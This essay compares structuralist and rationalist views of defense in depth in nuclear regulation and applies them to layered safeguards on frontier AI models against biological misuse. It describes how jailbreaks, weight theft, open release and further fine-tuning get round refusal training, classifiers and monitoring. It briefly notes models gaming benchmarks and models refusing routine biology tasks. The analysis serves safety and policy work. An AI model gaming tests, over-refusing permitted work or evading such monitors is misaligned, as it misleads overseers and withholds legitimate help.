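# Fixed or Risk-Based Layers: Structuralist and Rationalist Views of Frontier AI Safeguards

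## Two views of layered protection, in reactors and in AI

Defense in depth means protecting people from a dangerous technology with several layers, so that the failure of one layer does not by itself cause harm. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea in the 1950s, and developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now describe their safeguards in the same terms. Nuclear regulators have long disagreed about why a reactor needs its layers. Structuralists hold that certain layers must exist regardless of the estimated probability of needing them. Rationalists treat layers as compensation for the gaps and uncertainties in a risk analysis, and want enough of them to meet an acceptance criterion, which is the maximum risk allowed for the system. AI developers face the same choice but know much less about how likely the harm is.

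### The layers of a reactor

The danger in a nuclear reactor comes from fission products, the radioactive material that builds up in the fuel as the reactor runs. Three physical barriers hold that material in. The fuel pellets sit inside sealed metal tubes, called cladding. The tubes sit inside a steel reactor vessel, through which cooling water flows, and a leak-tight containment structure surrounds the vessel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in a 2016 history of defense in depth, gives these barriers as the classic example of the idea, since all three must fail before the radiation can reach anyone outside. Emergency planning is the last layer, and it limits the harm once material has escaped, through sheltering, evacuation and potassium tablets.

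*How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) also divides the same protection by function, starting with measures that keep the reactor stable, such as flood-tight doors and earthquake-resistant buildings. If something still disrupts the reactor, emergency cooling takes over. Containment, filtered vents and water sprays then guard against a release, and emergency plans protect the public if one happens. Within a layer, engineers follow three principles, which Drouin illustrates with pumps. Redundancy means having several pumps where one would do. Independence means giving each pump its own piping and compartment. Diversity means driving some pumps with electric motors and others with steam, so that one fault is less likely to stop them all.

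Agencies disagree on how many layers defense in depth has. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which applies ideas from reactor safety to AI, cites counts from two (prevention and mitigation) to five. Tom Kress, a reactor safety expert who advised the NRC, pointed out in 1997 that nearly everything the agency does fits the usual description of defense in depth. This is a practical problem because anyone who wants to keep a requirement can defend it as part of defense in depth.

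### Deterministic analysis and probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have two ways of showing that a reactor is safe enough. In a deterministic safety analysis, they choose a set of severe accidents in advance, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and show that the plant withstands each one. NRC's *Deterministic (probabilistic)*, a glossary entry, calls these accidents a "bounding subset", meaning that a plant that withstands them should also withstand milder ones. The plant passes or fails regardless of how often such pipes break.

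A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) brings the frequencies in. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out the steps. Analysts first name the outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a protective system either works or fails. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces the combinations of failures that would disable it. They estimate the chance of human error as well. Then they multiply and add:

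core damage frequency = the sum, over all starting events, of (how often the event occurs × the probability that the failures after it damage the core)

Another NRC glossary entry, *Core damage frequency*, defines the result as the likelihood that an accident could damage the fuel, given the reactor's design and operation. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in a thousand years of operation, and emergency cooling fails in one of every hundred such breaks. This sequence contributes one core-damage accident per hundred thousand years. Ten equally frequent sequences would bring the total to one accident per ten thousand years.

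A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage, and its uncertainties are relatively small because engineers understand the machinery well. A Level 2 PRA also estimates how much radioactive material escapes and how fast. A Level 3 PRA estimates deaths, illness and economic loss, and its uncertainties are the largest because these outcomes depend on factors such as the wind. The NRC describes two ways to stay confident despite the uncertainty. Regulators can impose margins and layers strict enough to cover it, or analysts can improve the PRA until a smaller margin gives the same confidence.

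### The 1999 paper that named the two views

In the late 1990s, as the NRC moved toward "risk-informed" regulation, a dispute arose over how much weight PRA should carry against defense in depth. Some of the agency's expert advisers thought that appeals to depth were holding the change back. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, a letter to the agency's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999) complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" against changes that risk calculations supported. For example, officials had been reluctant to set new, risk-informed limits on leakage from the thin tubes in a plant's steam generators, because the tubes count as one of the barriers.

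The committee attached *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1999), a short conference paper by one of its senior fellows and three of its members. Sorensen and colleagues worried that arbitrary appeals to defense in depth might waste the benefits of PRA, but also that a regulator that trusted PRA too much might let the layers of protection weaken. They sorted existing opinion into two models, structuralist and rationalist, and the NRC history later adopted those names.

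Structuralists find defense in depth in the structure of the regulations and of the plants built to comply with them. They work out the layers by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" If the cladding fails, the vessel must hold the material. If the vessel fails, there must be a containment, and if the containment leaks, there must be a plan for evacuating people. This reasoning doesn't use probabilities. Regulators write the answers into the regulations, and in the structuralists' view a plant that complies has enough layers. Structuralists also insist on a balance between preventing accidents, stopping them early and limiting their consequences, so a plant with excellent pumps still needs a containment. Sorensen and colleagues say that containment and emergency planning must be there regardless of how likely they are to be needed.

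Rationalists count as defense in depth whatever engineers add to make up for uncertain and incomplete knowledge of how accidents start and develop. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Set quantitative acceptance criteria, for instance a maximum core damage frequency.
2. Analyze the system with PRA to establish that it meets them.
3. Evaluate the uncertainties in the analysis, above all those from anything the model leaves out, and decide what to add to compensate.

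Analysts still use engineering judgment in this procedure, but only after they have taken the calculation as far as they can. Extra layers are meant to raise confidence that the plant is safe enough, so a rationalist wants more of them when the analysis is weaker.

The committee's letter gives the example of a design with a core damage frequency of one in ten thousand years of operation and a containment that would fail in about half of those accidents. Earlier NRC studies indicated that such a plant generally meets the safety goal for prompt deaths. The committee thought the two figures were not enough to judge whether the design had sufficient depth, and that the regulator must also set a limit on the uncertainty in the estimate of large, early releases of radioactive material. If the uncertainty exceeds the limit, the designer has to provide more depth, perhaps through a better containment,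 or lower the estimated release frequency until that much uncertainty is tolerable.

The two views disagree most sharply about containment. The letter concedes that if regulators applied the rationalist view at every level, a reactor could conceivably meet its release limit with no containment. A structuralist would conclude from that result that the method had gone wrong, while a consistent rationalist would have to accept it, provided the uncertainty was small enough.

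Sorensen and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the two models are "not generally in conflict". Both deal with uncertainty, and neither offers a reliable way to tell when there is enough depth. Under both, knowledgeable people ultimately discuss the risks and agree on what to provide. But structuralists treat defense in depth as the fundamental value and use PRA to measure how well a plant has achieved it, while rationalists make depth subordinate to the risk analysis.

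The paper then offers two options. Under the first, regulators would adopt the rationalist view throughout and treat defense in depth as a supplement to risk analysis. Under the second, the hybrid view, they would keep the structuralist view for the high-level lines of defense and use the rationalist view for the detailed measures below them. A later section applies the hybrid view to AI.

Fire protection shows how the lower level would work. A PRA can estimate how often fires start in places where they could burn the cables of two redundant systems at once, but the estimate depends heavily on judgment, so the committee would add strict controls and inspections in those places. Fire PRAs of the time left out smoke, so the committee would prescribe barriers against it.

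The paper recommended the hybrid as the pragmatic choice because it fitted most of the existing rules. But it expressed "little doubt" that the rationalist option would eventually provide the strongest theoretical foundation, once PRA could adequately model most of the phenomena that matter. That condition matters a good deal when the argument is applied to AI, whose risk models are younger. The paper judged that the structuralist approach had served the industry well for safety, but had sometimes imposed excessive burdens and had missed some significant accident sequences that only PRA revealed, including one in which coolant escapes through a connected system and can bypass the containment entirely. The paper is a preliminary proposal of a few pages and compares no plants or accident records, so it is more useful as a clear statement of the two positions than as evidence for either.

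The NRC has still not chosen between the two views. In March 2026, the agency completed a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, as Nuclear News (2026) reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. Section 53.250 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defense in depth*, requires plants to have enough depth to "compensate for uncertainties" in the safety analysis, which is the rationalist's reason for adding layers. It also forbids exclusive reliance on any single design feature, human action or program, however robust, a rule that fits the structuralist view. *Part 53*, a commentary from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, objects that this second requirement can force extra layers onto reactors with strong inherent safety, adding complexity without materially changing the risk.

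### The layers around an AI model

AI developers have assembled their own layers of protection over the past few years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the term "frontier mitigations" in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) for measures that reduce the risk of severe harm from a model's advanced capabilities. The report concentrates on three threats: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behavior by the AI itself. It groups the measures into limits on capability, behavioral alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and a supporting ecosystem.

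A plan from the developer Anthropic (2023) provides a concrete set of layers. The company first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling severe risks, in September 2023, and published this non-binding plan for stronger safeguards in October 2024. The plan has four layers against misuse, each meant to catch what passes the one before, and a separate list of security controls. The table adds two layers that work inside the model. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy of them can run it.

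| Layer | How it works | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | The developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering its training data | Harm from knowledge the model never acquired, even if every later layer fails |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Open requests for help from people with no way around a refusal |
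| Access controls | Staff vet any partner who needs looser safeguards, such as a safety tester | Untrusted users obtaining a less protected version |
| Real-time classifiers | Separate AI models score each prompt, and each answer as it appears, and can trigger an intervention | Dangerous exchanges that the main model failed to refuse |
| Asynchronous monitoring | A cheap model scans content afterwards and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one | Misuse too subtle for the fast filters, and further misuse by the same route |
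| Incident response | Staff patch a newly found jailbreak, retrain the classifiers and escalate hard cases to human reviewers | Repeated use of a jailbreak after its discovery |
| Security | Several people must authorize access to the weights, and staff watch for intruders | Theft of the model |

Together these layers make up the model's safeguard stack, but different attackers face different layers. Someone trying to make a weapon with the public version of a model has to get past refusal training and the classifiers, and then evade monitoring. A thief who copies the weights can avoid all three, because classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's computers and further training can remove refusal training. Theft is therefore like the accident in which coolant escapes around the containment, since both bypass several layers at once. Most of the stack works by preventing misuse or interrupting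 it early. Only incident response comes close to a reactor's emergency plan, and even that mainly prevents further misuse and does little for people already harmed.

AI developers and researchers refer to defense in depth by name. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its approach to misuse, that OpenAI lists it as a core principle, and that the researcher Neel Nanda has argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is best seen as one layer among several. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* adapts the NRC's definition and cites the agency's history of the concept. But the words "structuralist" and "rationalist" seem to have stayed in the nuclear literature. AI developers do not use them, and searches have found no AI author who does. Calling a company's policy structuralist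 or rationalist is therefore an outside interpretation.

### Frameworks, thresholds and safety cases

The policies open to that interpretation are safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they will test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, dates the first framework to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.

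Many frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a threshold resembles the rationalist's acceptance criterion, but it marks what a model can do, whereas an acceptance criterion limits how often harm may happen or how much of it. A developer can establish that a model has crossed a capability threshold without knowing whether anybody will misuse the model.

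Estimating risk from a system's capabilities requires a risk model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modeling as both building scenarios that lead step by step from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. On this account, the score from a capability test is an input to a risk model. The score does not cover who would attempt the harm, against what target, or by which route. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues found that published attempts to estimate AI risk had largely stopped at measuring capabilities.

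A developer may also write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a report that argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use such documents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that the argument should follow the system from development through use after release. Either nuclear view can supply the reasoning. A structuralist would show that every required layer exists and works. A rationalist would show that the residual risk, the risk remaining with the safeguards in place, is below the criterion after accounting for uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case does not replace a risk model, because the people who write it do not set out to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is.

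### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose tests show that a new model can give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer wants to release the model but cannot say how likely misuse is, because it does not know how many people would try, how many of them would get past the safeguards, or how many could then do the laboratory work. Which layers of protection must the developer have in place?

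A structuralist can begin without any of those numbers by asking what happens if each layer fails. If refusal training fails, a classifier must block the answer. If someone finds a jailbreak that also gets past the classifier, the developer needs monitoring to detect it and staff ready to respond. Since the weights might leak, the developer needs security as well. No step in this reasoning requires knowing the probabilities, but it does require a defensible list of layers and a rule for when to stop asking what else could fail.

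The rationalist would first ask what level of risk is acceptable and then try to show that the model stays below it. This developer cannot show that. The rationalist view calls for more protection to compensate for greater uncertainty, and the uncertainty here is enormous, so releasing the model with few safeguards would not be justified. A rationalist might well ask for every layer on the structuralist's list, and perhaps for a delay while somebody builds a better risk model.

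The two views can lead to different decisions when a layer is burdensome. Monitoring, for example, uses computing power and requires examining users' conversations. If the developer reported after a year that its classifiers stopped nearly every attack in testing, and proposed to drop the monitoring, the rationalist would want to see the calculation and its uncertainty, and could in principle agree. The structuralist would ask what happens when the classifiers fail, and would refuse whatever the calculation showed.

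## The case for requiring fixed layers

A structuralist who refuses to drop monitoring, whatever the calculation shows, owes the developer a reason. Nobody in AI appears to have written that reason out in structuralist terms, but the nuclear literature supplies the parts of an argument:

1. Some harms are intolerable.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate how often a given layer will be needed to prevent them.
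3. Strength in one kind of protection cannot make up for the absence of another kind.
4. So certain kinds of protection must be present whatever the estimate.

### How far the premises hold

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the breakup of the aircraft disabled two more, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, kept the bomb from detonating. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recounts the accident in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* as a warning against relying on a handful of layers. When a failure could be that bad, cutting a layer to save money looks reckless. The premise that a harm is intolerable rules out omitting a whole kind of protection because the expected loss looks small. It can't rule out accepting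 any risk at all, since anyone who permits the release of a capable model accepts some chance of misuse.

The claim about estimates has good support in the biological case. Aviation regulators can require that flight controls fail no more than once in a billion working hours, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that AI regulation has no comparable threshold or instrument. Studies of how much AI helps would-be attackers also have mixed results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomized study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, and a 2026 study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The review warns against comparing such results directly, and neither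 study measures how many people would attempt an attack.

A rationalist could accept all this and respond by adding more of whatever protection works best. The structuralist case therefore depends on the claim that one kind of protection cannot replace another. When engineers strengthen a layer, they mostly strengthen it against failures that somebody has foreseen. A later layer that acts on the results of a failure can help even if nobody foresaw the cause. The NRC's 2007 study of rules for future reactors gives this reason for containment. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) quotes the study's requirement that a plant have some further means of preventing a release, whatever features already hold the material in, to protect against "unknown phenomena and threats". This reasoning works only if the later layer doesn't share the weakness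 that defeated the earlier one, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Deriving a stack for biological misuse

The developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon might begin by removing dangerous material from the training data, but this can fail. According to Chan and colleagues, testers got ESM3, a model that designs proteins, to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial prompts in a large fraction of attempts, even though its developers had removed the relevant sequences from its training data.

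So a general-purpose model also needs to refuse dangerous requests. In April 2026, Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). That still lets through one in fifty, and a determined user can rephrase and try again. Disguised requests are harder to catch. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and found that frontier models missed many concealed threats.

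The developer then adds a classifier, monitoring and human reviewers, as in the earlier example. Monitoring helps because a pattern across fifty conversations may reveal what no single conversation does. The reviewers need the authority to close an account. So far, each step follows easily from the one before, and the developer controls every layer.

But if the reviewers find the user a day after the model gave a dangerous answer, closing the account doesn't take the answer back. The user still has to obtain biological material, often by ordering synthetic DNA, so the next layer is a DNA company that checks its orders and customers. This layer has known gaps. Chan and colleagues describe AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins that passed existing screening until developers revised it, and buyers can split an order among several companies or use a benchtop machine. If screening fails too,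 the remaining layers are disease surveillance, drugs and vaccines.

From here the derivation is much less obvious, partly because an AI developer cannot screen other companies' DNA orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the move in the United States from voluntary screening toward legal requirements. But current US policy covers federally funded science and leaves everyone else to Congress, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio set a goal that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Letting an AI developer compensate in the meantime by strengthening its own classifiers would mean that one kind of protection can replace another after all. Without that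 option, the developer's release date depends on Congress.

Open release raises a harder problem. Like theft, it puts a model beyond the developer's monitoring and screening, and Chan and colleagues note that the developer can no longer withdraw access either. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. A strict structuralist would have to forbid open release of any model above the threshold and, by the same reasoning, condemn much of current practice in biology. In one assessment, 61.5% of the specialized biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

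The question "What if this fails?" also has different answers depending on the cause of the failure. A classifier might fail because of a jailbreak, because a thief has copied the model, or because an employee has switched the classifier off. Each cause suggests a different next layer, and the structuralist cannot rank them without probabilities.

### What could serve as containment

Structuralists require a balance between prevention and mitigation. Kress pointed out in 1997 that "balanced" does not mean "equal", and he thought the NRC still needed to clarify what balance it wanted. Drouin and colleagues quote a more definite proposal, from the debate over the NRC's 1986 safety goals, that containment should fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core-damage accidents.

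An engineer applying that limit assumes that the core is already damaged and estimates how often containment then fails. The estimate doesn't depend on how often core damage occurs. An AI developer could similarly give its testers a working jailbreak and count how often its staff stop them before they collect anything dangerous. The developer wouldn't need to know how many real attackers exist. If the staff missed ten of 200 campaigns in a hypothetical test, mitigation would have failed in 5% of cases, five times the limit in the reactor proposal.

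The developer would first have to decide what counts as the accident. Monitoring, account closures and DNA screening limit the consequences if the accident is a dangerous answer, but they count as prevention if it is the release of a pathogen. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a biosecurity study from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides the subject the second way. It places AI safeguards and DNA screening under prevention, then covers detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. Under that division, an AI developer with every safeguard described so far would have almost no mitigation of its own.

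A reactor's containment holds back radioactive material regardless of what released it. DNA screening is the closest equivalent for biological misuse, because a company can check an order without knowing which model, jailbreak or textbook helped the customer. For AI agents that operate laboratory equipment, Chan and colleagues recommend restricting access to tools and requiring human authorization before safety-critical actions. These measures would contain what the agent does, but no safeguard can contain an answer that a user has already read.

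Public health would serve as the emergency-planning layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes better pathogen detection and faster development of drugs and vaccines as a likely key mitigation, especially given the limits of current safeguards. Governments would have to run most of this, but a structuralist could reasonably require each developer to have a rehearsed procedure for telling health authorities and DNA companies what a misuser had learned and when.

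### Fixing a function or fixing a device

A rule can require a function, such as detecting misuse, or a specific device, such as a particular classifier. The difference matters for models like Evo 2 and ESM3, which work on biological sequences and cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. A rule requiring refusal training would make no sense for them, but a rule requiring developers to keep dangerous outputs away from untrusted users would still apply. A developer could comply by vetting users and screening the sequences that the model generates.

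Nuclear regulators faced the same problem with containment. They had written most of their rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, but newer designs use other coolants and fuels that may hold radioactive material in other ways. Doane (2018), in *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors*, asked the NRC's commissioners to approve a method based on "functional containment", meaning a barrier or set of barriers that effectively limits the escape of radioactive material. Reactors must still limit releases under this method, but the building around the reactor need not be one of the barriers if the others are sufficient.

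The NRC's 2007 study had already listed five "protective strategies" that every future plant should have, which its staff chose by engineering judgment as a minimal set. They suggest what a list of functions for AI might look like:

| Strategy for reactors | Possible function for AI | Devices that could perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection against attack, sabotage and theft | Keep control of the weights | Authorization by several people, monitoring for intruders |
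| Stable operation, so that few events upset the plant | Make dangerous answers rare | Data filtering, refusal training, vetting of users |
| Protective systems that respond to an upset | Detect and interrupt misuse | Classifiers, review of logs, account closures |
| Barriers that hold radioactive material | Keep dangerous help from becoming a weapon | DNA screening, limits on laboratory agents |
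| Protective actions after a release | Limit harm to the public | Warnings to health authorities, disease surveillance, vaccines |

A rule that fixes functions rather than specific barriers again requires measurement. An inspector can see whether a containment building exists, but needs a performance criterion to judge whether other barriers serve the same function. In Doane's method, designers derive these criteria by analyzing categories of accident, which they select partly by estimated frequency. The NRC's advisory committee supported the method but cautioned that setting criteria for individual components would not be easy. An AI regulator could start with simpler measurements. Counting how often a monitoring system catches planted misuse is much easier than predicting how often real misuse will occur, although someone would still have to choose the passing score.

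### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal

The AI proposal closest to a structuralist one is the "functional approach" in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, which the institute first published in October 2023. The paper recommends starting with the activities that every developer must perform, because governance, access controls and monitoring can help against risks that nobody has seen before. Two other approaches would supplement this one. One lists safety work for each stage of a model's development, and the other catalogs attackers' techniques.

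A developer would begin with a broad list of functions. The institute suggests the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four: govern, map, measure and manage. The developer would pick the framework's most important subcategories, using guidance on catastrophic risk from the University of California, Berkeley, then put several independent measures in place for each. To identify possible misuses, for example, it could combine scenario analysis with a catalog of known risks, assign the work to several independent teams, and have others challenge the results. If adequate measures didn't exist, the developer might have to create them and delay deployment.

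This approach is structuralist because it fixes the categories in advance, though it leaves the measures open. But the categories are mostly management activities. Three teams studying misuse may produce a better analysis than one, but none of them directly blocks a dangerous answer from reaching a user. The fixed list also includes the rationalist's first step, setting limits on tolerable risk, as one of its high-priority activities.

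The institute applied its frameworks to the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. It found too little coverage of governance, pre-deployment reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and monitoring and incident response after deployment. A fixed list exposes such gaps well because an empty category is easy to see without estimating risk.

### Objections to a fixed list

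Critics of the structuralist view can fairly say that somebody simply chose the list of layers. The NRC has collected its own past statements, and their lists differ. One has high quality in design, construction and operation as the first line of defense, followed by systems that prevent accidents and systems that limit consequences. Another starts with preventing accidents, then adds systems that correct faults and equipment that mitigates serious accidents. The agency's advisers wanted a justification, as quantitative as possible, that each measure was both necessary and sufficient. A structuralist can reply that the lists group the same functions differently, and that a plant with no means of limiting consequences would fail under either. Rationalists also make choices, as the same advisers later acknowledged when they wrote that how good each measure should be is largely "a value judgment".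 These replies are a fair defense of requiring five broad functions, but they do little to support any particular list of thirty safeguards.

Asking what happens if each layer fails also doesn't show when to stop adding layers. Kress complained in 2000 that no criterion existed for limiting defense in depth. A structuralist could stop once every function has a layer, and could borrow the "N+1" principle that Kress had proposed in 1997. In ordinary engineering use, N+1 means having one more than the number needed, so that the function survives a single failure. For AI, that might mean two independent ways of detecting misuse. But it is hard to see how a structuralist could justify one spare rather than three without some estimate of how often layers fail. Kress paired his principle with acceptance criteria for core damage and containment failure.

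AI also changes faster than reactors do. The institute notes that in 2016 the most advanced AI was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and that researchers invented the design behind today's language models only in 2017. A later section covers Anthropic's experience with fixed lists, which bears on the same problem. Structuralists reply that rules should fix functions, which outlast devices. That helps, but functions can also become outdated, so any list would need a set date for revision. For example, a list written for chatbots might cover dangerous answers but omit dangerous actions, and Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have already directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

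Developers could also comply only on paper, by installing a weak classifier. The institute expects its focus on outcomes to help avoid "checklist compliance", if developers apply it well. Testing whether each layer works is a better safeguard. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of DNA providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic simulated attacks, a goal that a company can't meet merely by owning screening software. Developers can game tests too, as Chan and colleagues warn of models optimized to score well on a benchmark, so testers would need to keep changing the attacks.

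The objection about cost is the hardest to answer. Money and staff spent on a required layer cannot go to a better one, and *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that a single highly secure layer may be better than several poor ones against an adversary capable of finding the weak point in each. Safeguards can also burden users. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that models refused a significant share of routine biology tasks, which hinders legitimate research.

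Structuralists can answer that knowing which layer is "better" requires the very estimates that nobody can trust. But some comparisons are easy. If testers defeat a classifier every time, money spent on it is wasted no matter how many attackers there are, and a structuralist should accept replacing it with another device that performs the same function. The choice is harder when a layer works moderately well but is very expensive, as monitoring may be. A structuralist then has to insist that the developer pay for it, even though the same money might have bought more safety elsewhere.

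## The case for sizing layers to uncertain risk estimates

Rationalists would decide where to spend that money by estimating how much each layer lowers the risk. Their three-step procedure for reactors can also be applied to AI. The acceptance criterion might be the highest tolerable frequency of deadly biological attacks that the model makes possible. The developer estimates the risk that would remain with its planned safeguards, then adds safeguards until the model would meet the criterion even if the true risk were considerably higher than estimated.

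### From an estimate to a number of layers

Estimating the residual risk requires a way to combine the layers. In the simplest model, an attempt at misuse causes harm only if it gets past all of them. Each layer has a miss probability, the chance that it fails to stop an attempt that reaches it. If the layers are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of another more likely, then:

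harm frequency = unprotected frequency × the product of the layers' miss probabilities

The unprotected frequency is how often the harm would occur with no safeguards. Independence between layers is a strong assumption, since one jailbreak may defeat several. Most current AI risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, rarely with good reason, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts.

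The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's median estimate of the frequency of attacks without safeguards is 0.01 a year, or one a century, and the developer thinks the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower. Its target is 0.0001 a year, or one in ten thousand years. Each layer misses one attempt in ten, so two layers bring the median down to the target (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001).

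With only two layers, though, there is an even chance that the true frequency exceeds the target. A more cautious developer would try to meet the target at the 95th percentile, so that by its own estimate the true frequency has only a 5% chance of exceeding the target. The number of layers then depends on how far the 95th percentile lies above the median.

| Unprotected frequency per year | With two layers | With three layers | With four layers |
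|---|---|---|---|
| Median: 0.01 | **0.0001** | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| 95th percentile, if 10 times the median: 0.1 | 0.001 | **0.0001** | 0.00001 |
| 95th percentile, if 100 times the median: 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | **0.0001** |

The bold figures show where each row reaches the target. The median is the same in every row, so uncertainty alone accounts for the third and fourth layers. Research can therefore replace a layer. If a better risk model lowered the 95th percentile from 100 times the median to 10 times, the developer could meet its target with three layers instead of four.

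The result depends heavily on how many attempts each layer stops. If each one stopped only half, the developer would need seven layers at the median and fourteen in the most uncertain case. Fourteen independent layers around a model are hard to imagine, so a rationalist would probably conclude that the developer should not release it. Errors in the miss probabilities also compound. If each of four layers misses two attempts in ten rather than the estimated one, harm is sixteen times as frequent as the developer calculated.

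The same arithmetic gives a value to each layer. John Garrick, a risk analyst, suggested calculating a reactor's core damage frequency with and without each safety function to see what that function contributes. He was speaking at a joint meeting of the NRC's advisory committees on reactors and nuclear waste (NRC, transcript of *ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting, January 13, 2000*).

Garrick's comparison could settle the earlier dispute about monitoring. Suppose the four layers are refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and DNA screening, and the unprotected frequency at the 95th percentile is one attack a year. If each layer misses one attempt in ten, the four together reduce the frequency to the target of 0.0001. Dropping monitoring would raise it to 0.001, ten times the target. But if the classifiers miss only one attempt in a hundred, the three layers other than monitoring give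 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, so the developer can drop monitoring and still meet its target. A rationalist would agree to drop monitoring if the classifiers performed as well against real attackers as they did in tests.

### Kress's limit on defense in depth

The three steps don't specify how much of the uncertainty the layers have to cover. Tom Kress, who co-chaired the January 2000 meeting with Garrick, tried to fill this gap. He complained that an engineer can't design anything from the statement that defense in depth compensates for uncertainty. He proposed defining defense in depth as a strategy for achieving acceptable risk, given the uncertainties, by dividing risk reduction appropriately between prevention and mitigation.

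According to the NRC history of defense in depth, his proposal starts with acceptance criteria that include the uncertainty, preferably as confidence levels. Such a criterion would set how often harm may occur and how confident the regulator must be that the true frequency is no higher. In the example above, a target of 0.0001 with 95% confidence requires three or four layers, whereas a duty to compensate for uncertainty is open-ended. A regulator who asked for a fifth layer would have to change the criterion or dispute the estimate.

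Kress insisted on including uncertainties even when they were hard to measure. "You have to quantify the whole thing," he told the meeting. Experts would have to estimate whatever a PRA could not supply, for the particular activity and perhaps for the particular facility. For example, a panel of AI experts might judge that forms of misuse missing from the risk model could raise the 95th percentile from 10 times the median to 100 times. The developer would then need a fourth layer.

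The reactor committee had suggested in its 1999 letter that regulators could apply the limit only to the uncertainties a PRA can quantify, and set it low enough to leave room for the rest. In the example, making the target ten times stricter would have the same effect as widening the estimate tenfold. This is easier to administer, but it hides the judgment about unknown risks inside the target, where outsiders can't easily challenge it.

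The last part of Kress's proposal divides the risk reduction between prevention and mitigation. He said that no equation could determine this division and that regulators would have to decide it as a matter of policy. He suggested that they might favor prevention when an activity is very hazardous, and a more equal balance when the uncertainties are large. AI misuse seems to be both very hazardous and very uncertain, so his guidance doesn't determine which division to use there.

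NRC staff quantified such a division at the same meeting. NRC's *Certified Minutes of the ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting* (2000) record their goals as at most one core-damage accident in ten thousand reactor-years and one large, early release in a hundred thousand. These goals allow roughly one such release for every ten core-damage accidents. An AI regulator with a target of 0.0001 could similarly require that prevention alone limit dangerous misuse to 0.001 cases a year, and that mitigation stop 90% of those cases. A developer with four good preventive layers and no mitigation would fail this test, even if its total risk met the target.

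### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

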